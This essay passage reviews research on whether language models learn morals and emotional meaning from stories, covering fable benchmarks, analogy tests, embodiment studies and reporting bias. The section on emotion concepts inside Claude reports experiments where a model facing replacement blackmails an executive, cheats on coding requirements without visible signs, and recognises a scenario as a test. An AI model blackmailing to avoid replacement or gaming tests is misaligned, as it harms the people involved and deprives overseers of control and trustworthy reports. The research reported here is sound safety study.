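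They did try to make memory less useful by altering the fables. They swapped characters for similar ones, gave characters traits from another fable, or added tautologies, which are sentences like "It is what it is" that are true but add nothing to the story. For each added trait or tautology, they included a matching wrong moral among the answers, such as "Accept things as they are". They tested only two models on these versions.

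| Change to the fables | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 73.6 |
| Characters swapped | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Traits injected | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Tautology at the start | 79.8 | 73.6 |
| Tautology at the end | 80.0 | 68.9 |
| Tautologies at both ends | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| All of these changes | 71.7 | 63.1 |

Swapping the characters made little difference, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. One altered fable, in which a volcano goes into labour and gives birth to a rat, is still easy to recognise for anyone who knows the fable of the mountain and the mouse.

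The tautologies lowered accuracy more. With all the changes made, GPT-4o chose one of the planted morals for about 11% of the fables, which accounts for most of its lost accuracy. Marcuzzo and colleagues think this suggests that the models rely on the beginnings and ends of texts instead of working out the moral. They may be right, but editors usually put the moral in a fable's last line. A person who read a fable ending "It is what it is" might well take that as the lesson, but nobody tested people on these versions. None of the alterations establishes how much the models remember. Marcuzzo and colleagues say that newly written fables would be a better test, though a more expensive one.

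### How good is the answer key?

Five graduates, all native English speakers, checked the test, with two of them answering the questions on each fable. The checks led Marcuzzo and colleagues to replace at least one moral or distractor in 152 fables, or 21% of the total. Some distractors suited the fable as well as the official moral did, and some official morals reflected outdated values. The corrections must have made the test fairer, but they also show that its builders had to decide what many of these fables teach. A model that scores 85% matches those decisions 85% of the time, and some of its other answers may be reasonable disagreements.

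Researchers who use such tests disagree about how definite the answers are. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) calls MORABLES the only one of its three benchmarks with "unambiguous normative correctness". *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) classes a similar fable task as subjective, although it too counts only one option as correct. Given the 152 repairs, "subjective" seems more accurate.

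### Newer models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a task from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, in which models also pick the moral of a short fable from a list. Twelve models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 74% on 150 of these questions. They averaged 89% on questions about cause and effect and 60% on reading comprehension questions from a graduate admissions exam. Since the twelve include some very small models, the strongest may have done much better than 74% on the fables. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models can predict their own mistakes, so each model also had to rate its effort and self-esteem in the same reply, which may have affected the scores.

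De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that Gemma 4 4B, a small model from 2026, scored 56.5% on MORABLES. That is well above the three small models in the original study and about level with the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, but the comparison is rough because Gemma could reason before it answered. Scores for the largest models of 2026 are hard to find, and they would be hard to interpret because MORABLES has been public since 2025 and may now be in the training data.

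The DeepMind researchers asked whether a model that learns to argue better about morality also judges better. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and had Gemma write eight answers at a time. Gemma then compared its own answers in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and training made it more likely to write the kind it preferred. Its verdicts became steadier. On difficult dilemmas from another test, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But its score on MORABLES fell to 53.4%, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

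Its answers also came to contain more "must" and "should" and less "because", so the training had apparently rewarded sounding like a moralist. This was one small model that graded its own work, and a larger model or an independent judge might give a different result. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident defence of a moral as evidence that the moral is right.

### Writing a moral

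A multiple-choice test can't give credit for a good moral that isn't on the list. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write its own morals for 144 stories in five or six genres (the paper gives both numbers), including folktales, summaries of books and films, personal stories from Reddit and political news. GPT-4 first answered easier questions, such as who the protagonist was and what the story was about, and then gave the moral in one sentence. Undergraduates answered the same questions but didn't have to write a summary.

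Three crowd workers then read each story with three morals, one by GPT-4 and two by students, and voted for the most and the least applicable. At least two of the three workers chose GPT-4's moral as the most applicable for 98 stories, or 68%. Random voting would have given it a majority about 26% of the time. The workers voted it the least applicable for only 11% of the stories.

The workers hardly agreed about which stories GPT-4 had handled best, though. A statistic called Fleiss's kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, and here it was 0.01. Suppose that every worker had a 63% chance of choosing GPT-4's moral, whatever the story. GPT-4 would then win a majority with probability

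$$0.63^3 + 3 \times 0.63^2 \times 0.37 \approx 0.69,$$

which is almost exactly what happened. Perhaps GPT-4's morals were better across the board. But the votes fit just as well with workers who liked the way GPT-4 writes. The workers didn't give reasons, but Hobson and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to describe causes and effects, as in "The pursuit of vengeance can lead to complex alliances and conflicts". Students wrote things like "Stay true to your convictions". GPT-4's morals also often covered two themes at once, which gives a reader two chances to find something that fits.

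Later models have done well in the same kind of comparison. Wu and Piper found that people preferred morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini to those written by other people, though the models' morals were less varied. Researchers who want a human baseline for this task now also have to check that people wrote it. Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the morals that people had submitted because they looked too much like a model's, and collected replacements from other people.

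Choosing a moral and writing one test different abilities. Marcuzzo and colleagues asked three models to do both, and the people who had checked the test rated how well each written moral fitted its fable, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.83 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.66, a tiny difference given how widely the ratings varied. When the same two models chose from a list, GPT-4o was ahead by ten points. Choosing requires a model to reject tempting alternatives, whereas a model writing its own moral can write something safe and general that few readers would object to.

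Writing a moral has its own difficulties. One fable's official moral is "Straws show how the wind blows", meaning that small details can reveal something larger. One model wrote that how strangers regard you reflects how the people closer to you see you. This fits the events of the fable but is too specific to them to be of much use elsewhere. Written morals are also hard to grade automatically, because their similarity to the official moral was only weakly related to how people rated them.

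### The general and the tumour

A good moral leaves out the characters, which ought to make it easier to apply to a new setting. Hobson and colleagues had a computer sort 1,760 folktales into groups. Comparing the full texts produced groups about kings and daughters, or boys and farmers, while comparing the morals GPT-4 had written for the tales produced groups about things like greed, courage and kindness. So GPT-4's morals can bring together stories that have little else in common. This doesn't show that a model, or a person, will think of the right story when facing a new problem.

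In "Analogical Problem Solving" (1980), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied whether people can apply the lesson of a story to a new problem. They used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

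Before trying the puzzle, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives, while a small group could pass safely. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all arrive together.

The general's solution also works for the doctor's problem, but most people don't notice. In these experiments and the ones that followed, roughly 10% of people thought of the converging rays without the story, about 30% did after reading it, and about 75% did once someone told them that the story might help. So most people could apply the story but had trouble realising that it was relevant.

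In a second paper, "Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer" (1983), Gick and Holyoak added a statement that served as a moral, saying that many small forces from different directions can do the work of one large force. It didn't help people who had read only one story. People did better when they had read two stories with the same solution and compared them, and then the statement helped too. This suggests that printing a moral under a fable does little to prepare readers for new situations. It also means that we couldn't infer much about transfer from a high score on MORABLES, even if a person had earned it.

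The tumour puzzle itself is a poor test of a current model. Textbooks have printed the puzzle with its solution for decades, so a model could recall the answer without using the story about the general.

### Analogies between stories

Most researchers have given models the easier task of recognising an analogy between stories they are shown. Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *StoryAnalogy*, collected 24,000 pairs of very short stories and had people judge how similar they were. On multiple-choice questions about which stories were analogous, ChatGPT got around 30% right, while people got over 85%. *ARN* (2023) separates near analogies, between stories on similar subjects, from far ones, where only the underlying pattern is the same. Models could largely recognise the near ones. On the far ones, GPT-4 scored below chance unless it was given worked examples, which suggests that shared subject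 matter was misleading it. Lessons from fables are nearly always far analogies, because readers apply them to situations that have little in common with the events of the story.

These results are three years old and come from even older models. Other researchers were already getting better results at the time. In "Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave models a story and asked which of two others was the better analogy. Both described similar events, but only one had the same causes as the first story. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than students, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.

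In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested how robust this result was. They used the same 18 problems but changed the order of the two answers and paraphrased the correct story without changing its plot. Neither change should matter to someone comparing plots. The order of the answers affected the GPT models but not the people. The models may also have been more sensitive than people to the paraphrasing, though Lewis and Mitchell are cautious about that result.

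Webb, Holyoak and Lu have replied to criticism of this kind, but mainly about a different task. Some of the critics' puzzles required a model to complete patterns of letters in a scrambled alphabet, and scores fell sharply. "Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2024) argues that these puzzles also require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models were bad at. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting performed about as well as people. This is a good answer to the criticism about letter puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the order of two stories should matter, since comparing them requires no counting.

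Order effects seem to get smaller as models get larger. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a small and a larger Gemma 4 model judge which of two arguments was better, showing them each pair in both orders. When people clearly preferred one argument, the small model's choice changed with the order 22.7% of the time, and the larger model's changed 2.6% of the time. This study used arguments rather than stories, but a current large model would probably do better on Lewis and Mitchell's test than the GPT models of 2024 did.

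Total scores can also hide what a model is doing. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models struggle with the same individual problems as people. It also checks whether BERT's numerical summaries of the stories already place the true analogy closer to the original than the false one. If they do, a model could pass by relying on general similarity, without working out why anything happened. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) probes models for analogies between narratives, and its title suggests that models may have knowledge they don't show in their answers. Similarly, many of Gick and Holyoak's readers knew the general's story but didn't use it until someone gave them a hint.

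### The crane at the office

The wolf and the crane can illustrate a test of transfer. Suppose a sales director has wiped a client database the day before an audit. He has let down everyone who ever did him a favour. He promises a promotion to any engineer who can restore the data, and one does so using her own login, which could get her fired. When she asks about the promotion, he tells her to be grateful that she still works there.

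Now suppose the engineer restores the data, keeps a secret copy, and threatens to publish it unless the director promotes her, and he refuses. Both versions have someone in trouble, a rescue, a request for a reward and a refusal, so both look like the fable.

| | The fable | The risky favour | The threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in trouble | A wolf with a bone in his throat | A director with a missing database | The same director |
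| What the helper risks | Her head | Her job | Her job |
| Why she gets no reward | The wolf never meant to pay | The director never meant to pay | She tried to blackmail him |
| What would have saved her | Staying away from the wolf | Turning the director down | Not making threats |

Only the risky favour has the same lesson as the fable. A model that compares events could choose either version, while one that compares reasons should choose the risky favour. The story analogies of Webb and his colleagues work this way. But choosing the right version isn't the same as applying the lesson, because someone has already paired the fable with the office story, and most of Gick and Holyoak's readers failed to make that kind of connection themselves.

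A better test would borrow their three conditions. The model would advise the engineer before she agrees to help, first without the fable, then after reading it among several unrelated texts, and then with a hint that one of those texts might be useful. The condition without the fable matters most. The tumour puzzle worked because few people could solve it unaided, whereas a current assistant may well tell the engineer to get the promise in writing even without the fable. The test would therefore need a case where the usual advice is to help, perhaps because the director is charming and his record is mentioned only in passing.

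The test would also need a version with an honest director. Suppose that reading the fable raises the share of answers advising the engineer to refuse from 40% to 70% when the director is a known cheat. If the share also rises from 10% to 40% when he has always kept his word, the fable has only made the model more suspicious of directors, and the first increase is not evidence of transfer.

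## Can the emotional meaning of a story be learned without feeling?

In Katherine Mansfield's short story "The Fly" (1922), a man called only "the boss" has lost his son in the First World War. Six years later, a visitor mentions that his own daughters have seen the son's grave in Belgium. When the visitor leaves, the boss orders that nobody disturb him for half an hour and sits down to weep, but no tears come. Then he notices a fly struggling in his inkpot. He lifts it out, admires the way it cleans its wings, and drops ink on it again and again until it dies. Afterwards he tries and fails to remember what he had been thinking about before he noticed the fly.

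### Four abilities

A reader might respond to this scene in four ways. First, she might name the boss's emotions, a grief he can no longer summon and then, once the fly is dead, a misery that frightens him. Second, she might predict how the scene affects other readers, who probably pity the boss until he starts dropping ink on the fly and then become uneasy. Third, she might enter a state that works like an emotion, making her read the next page more slowly and ring her father that evening, and fourth, she might feel sad.

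A system could name and predict feelings without having any. After processing thousands of novels, funeral speeches and letters of condolence, it could pick up that bereaved people often report numbness, that people who can't cry sometimes turn on something small, and that readers dislike cruelty to animals even when they pity the person responsible. From these patterns it could work out, without needing to feel sad, that the boss is grieving and that the ending will disturb people. Correct answers therefore don't show whether the system feels anything, since a reader in tears would give the same ones.

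A state in a model works like an emotion if it arises in the situations that provoke the emotion in people and changes the model's behavior in similar ways to how the emotion changes theirs. Researchers can look for such states. Feeling means there is something it is like to be in the state, and there is no agreed test for that.

### What Mary learns

The best-known argument that some knowledge comes only from experience is about colour. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what each wavelength of light does to the brain and when people say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument has three steps:

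1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So the physical facts leave something out.

Jackson concluded from this that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, though he later changed his mind. Many philosophers accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight. Others think she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett denied that she learns anything, arguing that we think she does only because we can't really imagine knowing all the physical facts. On all of these views except Dennett's, seeing the tomato gives Mary something that her books didn't.

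Now suppose Mary has never lost anyone, but has read every elegy and every study of bereavement. When her father dies, it seems that she will learn something about grief. A language model trained on text resembles her before the death. According to a paper described in a UCLA Health article, models that handle text, images and video are similarly limited, because they can describe a cup of water but can't know what it feels like to be thirsty. The paper also gives a measurable consequence of lacking a body. Several leading models failed a test that involved recognising a moving person from a few dots, which newborns can do. The test supports the claim about thirst less than it seems to, because a model that passed still wouldn't have been thirsty.

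The American philosopher L. A. Paul applies similar reasoning to decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never tasted a durian can't know what it tastes like, and someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for them. Having a child may also change what they care about. Paul concludes that such a person can't choose rationally by imagining how each future would feel and picking the better one. Asking parents doesn't solve the problem. She compares it to asking vampires whether to become one. They all recommend it, but they formed that opinion after becoming vampires.

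Jackson and Paul both consider what a person can learn without having an experience. Neither argument shows that a language model has no feelings, but if it has any, it didn't get them just by learning many facts about other people's feelings.

### Griefs that readers have not had

Paul's argument also raises a problem about human readers. Few people who read "The Fly" today have lost a son in a war. If they needed that experience to understand the boss, fiction could teach people only about feelings they had already had. A defender of language models can therefore reply that people learn through words about griefs they have never felt, and ask why a model couldn't do the same.

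The reply shows that a reader need not have had the very experience in the story, but not that she could understand it without ever having felt anything. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought he could form an idea of the missing shade from its neighbours. A reader who has lost a grandmother, or stood dry-eyed at a funeral and been ashamed of it, can form an idea of the boss's grief in a similar way. Her idea may still be wrong, as bereaved parents might tell her. But a system that has never felt anything has no related feelings to draw on.

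People born blind are a useful comparison. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. A person who has never seen red can follow a story in which someone ignores a red flag, but may get less than a sighted reader from a passage that depends on exactly how a sunset looked.

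A model should therefore miss more of some lessons than of others. Many readers would take from "The Fly" that a person can lose even their grief, and may then hurt something weaker as they have been hurt. A system without feelings could state that lesson, cite the ink the boss drops on the fly as evidence, and apply the lesson to a widower who stands at the grave thinking about parking. But it couldn't recognise its own behaviour at a funeral in the boss's inability to cry. If Nussbaum is right that feeling is one way of noticing what matters, the absence of feeling should also affect what the system notices. A researcher could look for such gaps by asking models and bereaved people to comment on the same unpublished story.

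### How models and people rate words

Xu and colleagues tested how much of a concept can come from language alone. They compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters. The ratings covered 18 features of each word. Seven were not directly about the senses or movement, including whether the word is pleasant and how exciting it is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience the thing by smell, and five were about moving a particular part of the body. Each model rated the words four times.

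The researchers then asked whether a model's ratings matched a person's as closely as two people's ratings match each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that the model's ratings matched less closely.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7 features) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
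| Motor (5 features) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version that covered only the GPT models, indicates how large the differences are. For pleasantness, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's average ratings was above 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For how far people experience something with their feet and legs, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

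GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The researchers found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to sight. The strength of a feature's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in that improvement, and about 26% in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. For the visual feature, the earlier version of the paper reports a rise from 0.27 to 0.76. Results for touch improved too, perhaps because people can often see how a thing would feel.

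This suggests that seeing images helps, but the newer models probably differed from the older ones in many other ways. Gemini had seen images and still didn't match people on any sensory feature. The best evidence that images made a difference is that the gains were concentrated where images ought to help.

One of the sensory features, interoception, matters especially for emotion. It is the sense of what is happening inside one's body, such as a racing heart or a tight throat. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell well short of people in rating how much words involve interoception, but GPT-4 roughly matched people even though it has no body. We can therefore learn little about feeling from these ratings. For excitement, for example, the models were told to rate how exciting "human beings think each word is", so a model that answers well has predicted what people will say.

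Listing a word's properties unprompted may be harder for models than rating them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people listed the properties a word brought to mind, this time with 21 models, including some of the strongest available. It reports a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts. It also cites evidence that, for people, emotion concepts depend more on sensations inside the body than other abstract concepts do. A model could thus give "grief" a high score for bodily sensation when asked, yet leave out the body when describing grief in its own words. That would be a serious weakness in a writer of fiction. But the paper also reports features related to sensation and internal states inside Google's Gemma models, so the models may have this information without using it.

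### Emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, tested whether models can name emotions and choose sensible responses to them. In December 2024 and January 2025 they gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. In a typical question, the model chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace.

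| Test | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an emotion | 78 | 60 |
| Identifying two emotions together | 85 | 67 |
| Choosing what someone in distress should do | 78 | 52 |
| Managing one's own emotions at work | 86 | 56 |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75 | 45 |
| Average | 81 | 56 |

The human scores came from the tests' original validation samples, which had between 112 and 200 people each and included many students. The models may have seen some of the questions, since three of the tests are available in full online. That probably doesn't fully explain the models' higher scores, because one of their biggest leads was on the test about managing one's own emotions, whose questions are under copyright.

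The answer keys are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about feeling, because psychological theories determine which answers are correct on most of the tests. In one theory, for example, people feel pride when they reach a goal through their own actions. A model that has learned from psychology textbooks has an advantage over a student who knows pride only from experience. Someone seeking advice might well benefit from the model's knowledge, but a person can feel proud and still get the question about pride wrong.

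Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people each took an original test and its new version. The average scores were almost identical, at 62% and 63%, but this was because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. On one test, people scored 93% on the new version and 69% on the original, while on the test of mixed emotions they scored 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 could write plausible emotional situations but was poor at predicting how hard people would find them.

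The researchers say their results concern reasoning about emotion and don't address whether AI can feel with someone. They also warn that real situations are often ambiguous and require reading between the lines. Fiction requires this too. Mansfield never says why the boss drowns the fly. When models from late 2023 summarised unpublished stories, they had the most trouble with what the writers had left unsaid.

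These tests are about what characters feel. *Literary Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Koul, 2023), a master's thesis at Stanford, takes up the different task of predicting what readers will feel. Koul asked models to estimate how strongly a narrative would affect people and how much empathy it would inspire. The narrative was either fiction or nonfiction, with or without "embedding", which in literary studies usually means telling one story inside another. The thesis proposes that models can distinguish the emotional effects of these presentations and can write a new story that matches the original in mood, form and content. Comparing presentations is a good idea, because a reader may react differently to a death once she learns that it really happened. But a researcher needs the reactions of people who have read the same versions to check whether a model predicted that difference correctly.

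### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Unlike these tests, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", about 205,000 stories in all. Each story had to convey the emotion without naming it.

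As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the "emotion vector" is what distinguishes that emotion from the rest:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}.$$

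They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly each emotion vector was present while the model processed new text.

One check used a message from someone who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active, although the writer still sounded cheerful. The model had connected the number with the danger, so the vector wasn't just picking up emotional words. Following a narrator who says he is fine when he isn't requires a similar inference.

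The arrangement of the vectors also resembled psychologists' maps of human emotions. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. The researchers don't find this surprising, since simpler systems that represent only the meanings of words might show much the same arrangement.

More important is their evidence that the vectors affect what the model does. They used a method called steering, which adds some of a vector to the activations while the model works:

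$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \hat{v}_e.$$

Here $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, $n$ is the typical length of an activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In a version of Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment, the model played an AI system that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one was too likely to identify the scenario as a test.

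In another test, the model had to write programs to meet requirements that it couldn't honestly satisfy. As the researchers raised "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, nothing in the model's writing looks desperate, so a reader would have seen no sign of the state that made cheating more likely.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions". They claim that the model represents emotion concepts, that these representations influence its behaviour, and that it probably acquired most of them by learning to predict human writing, including fiction. They say this doesn't show that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could. The steering results are good evidence that the representations influence behaviour, but they come from a company studying its own product and cover only one model.

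The researchers also describe how these states differ from human emotions. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The same vectors are used for the user, the assistant and any character in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state specific to one character and didn't find convincing evidence of one, although the model can recover what someone felt by looking back at earlier text. Readers are shocked when the boss forgets his son within minutes because they expect grief to last. A model could represent both the grief and that expectation without being in any lasting state of its own.

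*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with what scientists know about emotions in living things, and finds only partial support for calling the states emotions. It objects that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain, while Claude's representations are consistent and distinct. That seems irrelevant if the claim is only about function, since two systems can do the same job in different ways. Its stronger objection is that an emotion in an animal reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations change its output without doing all of this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. So Claude has some, but probably not all, of what the reader who rings her father has.

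Asking the model doesn't settle whether it feels anything. Before Sonnet 4.5 was trained as an assistant, it answered a question about being withdrawn from service by saying that it had no strong fear of being shut down. After that training, it said that if it has something like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence". The training may have given it a new feeling, or may only have changed how the assistant talks about itself.

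### Why a moving story doesn't show that its writer was moved

People mostly can't detect the missing feeling in what a model writes, at least in short pieces. In a study by Villanova University researchers, nearly 2,000 people couldn't tell AI-written stories from human ones, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the study, describes an experiment in which 1,498 adults each read one story, written by a person or an AI system. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually had. Readers found the AI-written stories better and more absorbing, but they also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it.

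An informal quiz by the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence gave a similar result. He posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog and asked readers to guess which were by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they couldn't tell reliably and preferred the AI-written ones. Success at 350 words doesn't mean that a model could keep a reader's interest through a novel. Earlier research also found a bias against AI authorship. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study in which readers rated stories lower when they believed that AI had written them, whoever the real author was.

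It would be a mistake to conclude that the models were moved, because part of a reader's response comes from what she believes about the author. In the Villanova experiment, readers rated the same words higher when they believed a person had written them, though what the author had or hadn't felt was the same in both cases. A reader who is told that nobody grieved over a story about grief may feel cheated, as she would by a fake memoir, but she couldn't have learned this from the story alone.

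The same problem had already come up with human performers. In *Paradox of the Actor*, written in the 1770s, Denis Diderot argued that great actors make audiences weep while staying calm themselves. He thought an actor who really suffered every night would be magnificent at the first performance and worn out by the third. Leo Tolstoy took nearly the opposite view in *What Is Art?*, published in the 1890s. He thought that art passes on a feeling the artist has had, and gave the example of a boy who meets a wolf and tells the story so that his listeners feel his fear. The boy may even invent the wolf, as long as he has felt the fear. A story by a system that has never been afraid isn't art by this definition. But listeners can't tell from the story whether the teller has felt the fear, because a boy who has never been afraid might have learned to tell it just as well.

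A language model learns to write about fear from people who were afraid. Its story about a dead son draws on letters, novels and memoirs by people who had lost someone, so a reader can learn something true about grief from it even if the model felt nothing. Katherine Mansfield, who wrote "The Fly" about a father whose son died in the First World War, didn't have to rely on other people's accounts. Her brother died in Belgium in 1915, when a grenade went off in his hand during a training exercise. The story doesn't mention him, and a reader who has never heard of him can find it just as painful.

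## Whose lessons does recorded text contain?

The First World War bereaved millions of families, and very few of them left anything a language model could learn from. But Katherine Mansfield turned her loss into a story, a magazine printed it, and people have since put it online. Which experiences end up in training text depends on what people bother to write down, what storytellers choose as a subject, and which books developers collect.

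### What people leave unwritten

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme call this gap reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In Google's counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, though everyone breathes all day and hardly anyone commits murder. In the same text, "was late" outnumbers "was on time" by about 15 to 1. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, but people mention plane crashes more than twice as often. That is over 7,000 mentions for each plane crash and nearly three for each motorcycle crash. These figures are rough because people also write about crashes from other years.

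People leave out what they expect others to know, and they write about what interests them. A machine that treats text as a complete picture of the world can therefore reach strange conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had no information about anyone else from that time.

The same gap affects fables. People return favours every day, but these ordinary exchanges rarely become stories. The wolf cheats the crane, and in another of Aesop's fables a mouse returns a lion's favour, a story worth telling because nobody expects a lion to need a mouse. Readers know from daily life roughly how often people keep their promises, but a model that treated fables as a fair sample could not estimate this.

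People imply a lot of what they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that someone who says "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and someone who says that a glass fell but didn't break implies that glasses usually do. Similarly, the crane in the fable asks for her reward because she expects the wolf to keep his word, so even a story about a broken promise contains evidence that people normally keep their promises.

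Early language models made poor use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT's top prediction for completing "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi also compared the models' scores for various actions with how often people do them, using a distance measure on which 0 is a perfect match. Simple word counts scored 2.94, which was closer to reality than RoBERTa at 3.08 or BERT and GPT-2 at 3.77. The models did capture some facts that people seldom write down, but when one version of GPT-2 was given a story in which a man turned on a tap, it continued with his blood spraying everywhere.

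Larger models did better, at least on colours. "Green banana" is more common in Google's collection of books than "yellow banana", since people don't usually mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that small models exaggerated this kind of bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same task to larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). For objects with one typical colour, word counts give the right colour 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%, while the smallest GPT-3 scored only 19.7%. Liu and colleagues caution that the big models may have memorised the colours from longer passages, which word counts don't capture. Even so, a model trained only on text had formed a fairly accurate picture of typical colours, which people seldom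 state.

More data and larger models don't always make up for what people leave unsaid. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone who posts a photograph might write "at the game today!" without mentioning that there are 37 people in it. In one large collection, only about 0.1% of captions described where things were in relation to each other. The models did badly on what the captions left out, and scaling up didn't fix this. Asking people for captions that included the missing information did help. The problem may persist with captions because they are very short, whereas a long book has more chances to mention a yellow banana.

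More recent text models often seem to know things that go unstated but fail to use them. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models tended to overlook obvious requirements, such as the need to bring the car, when a question contained distracting numbers. The models could often state these requirements when asked in another way.

No such test exists for how often people keep promises. Someone will eventually mention a banana's colour, but nobody counts how many favours people return. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models can separate possible events from impossible ones but have difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones, because unusual events are overreported. Readers of fiction need to make this second distinction all the time, because a betrayal that would shock people in one setting may be routine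 in another.

### What storytellers choose

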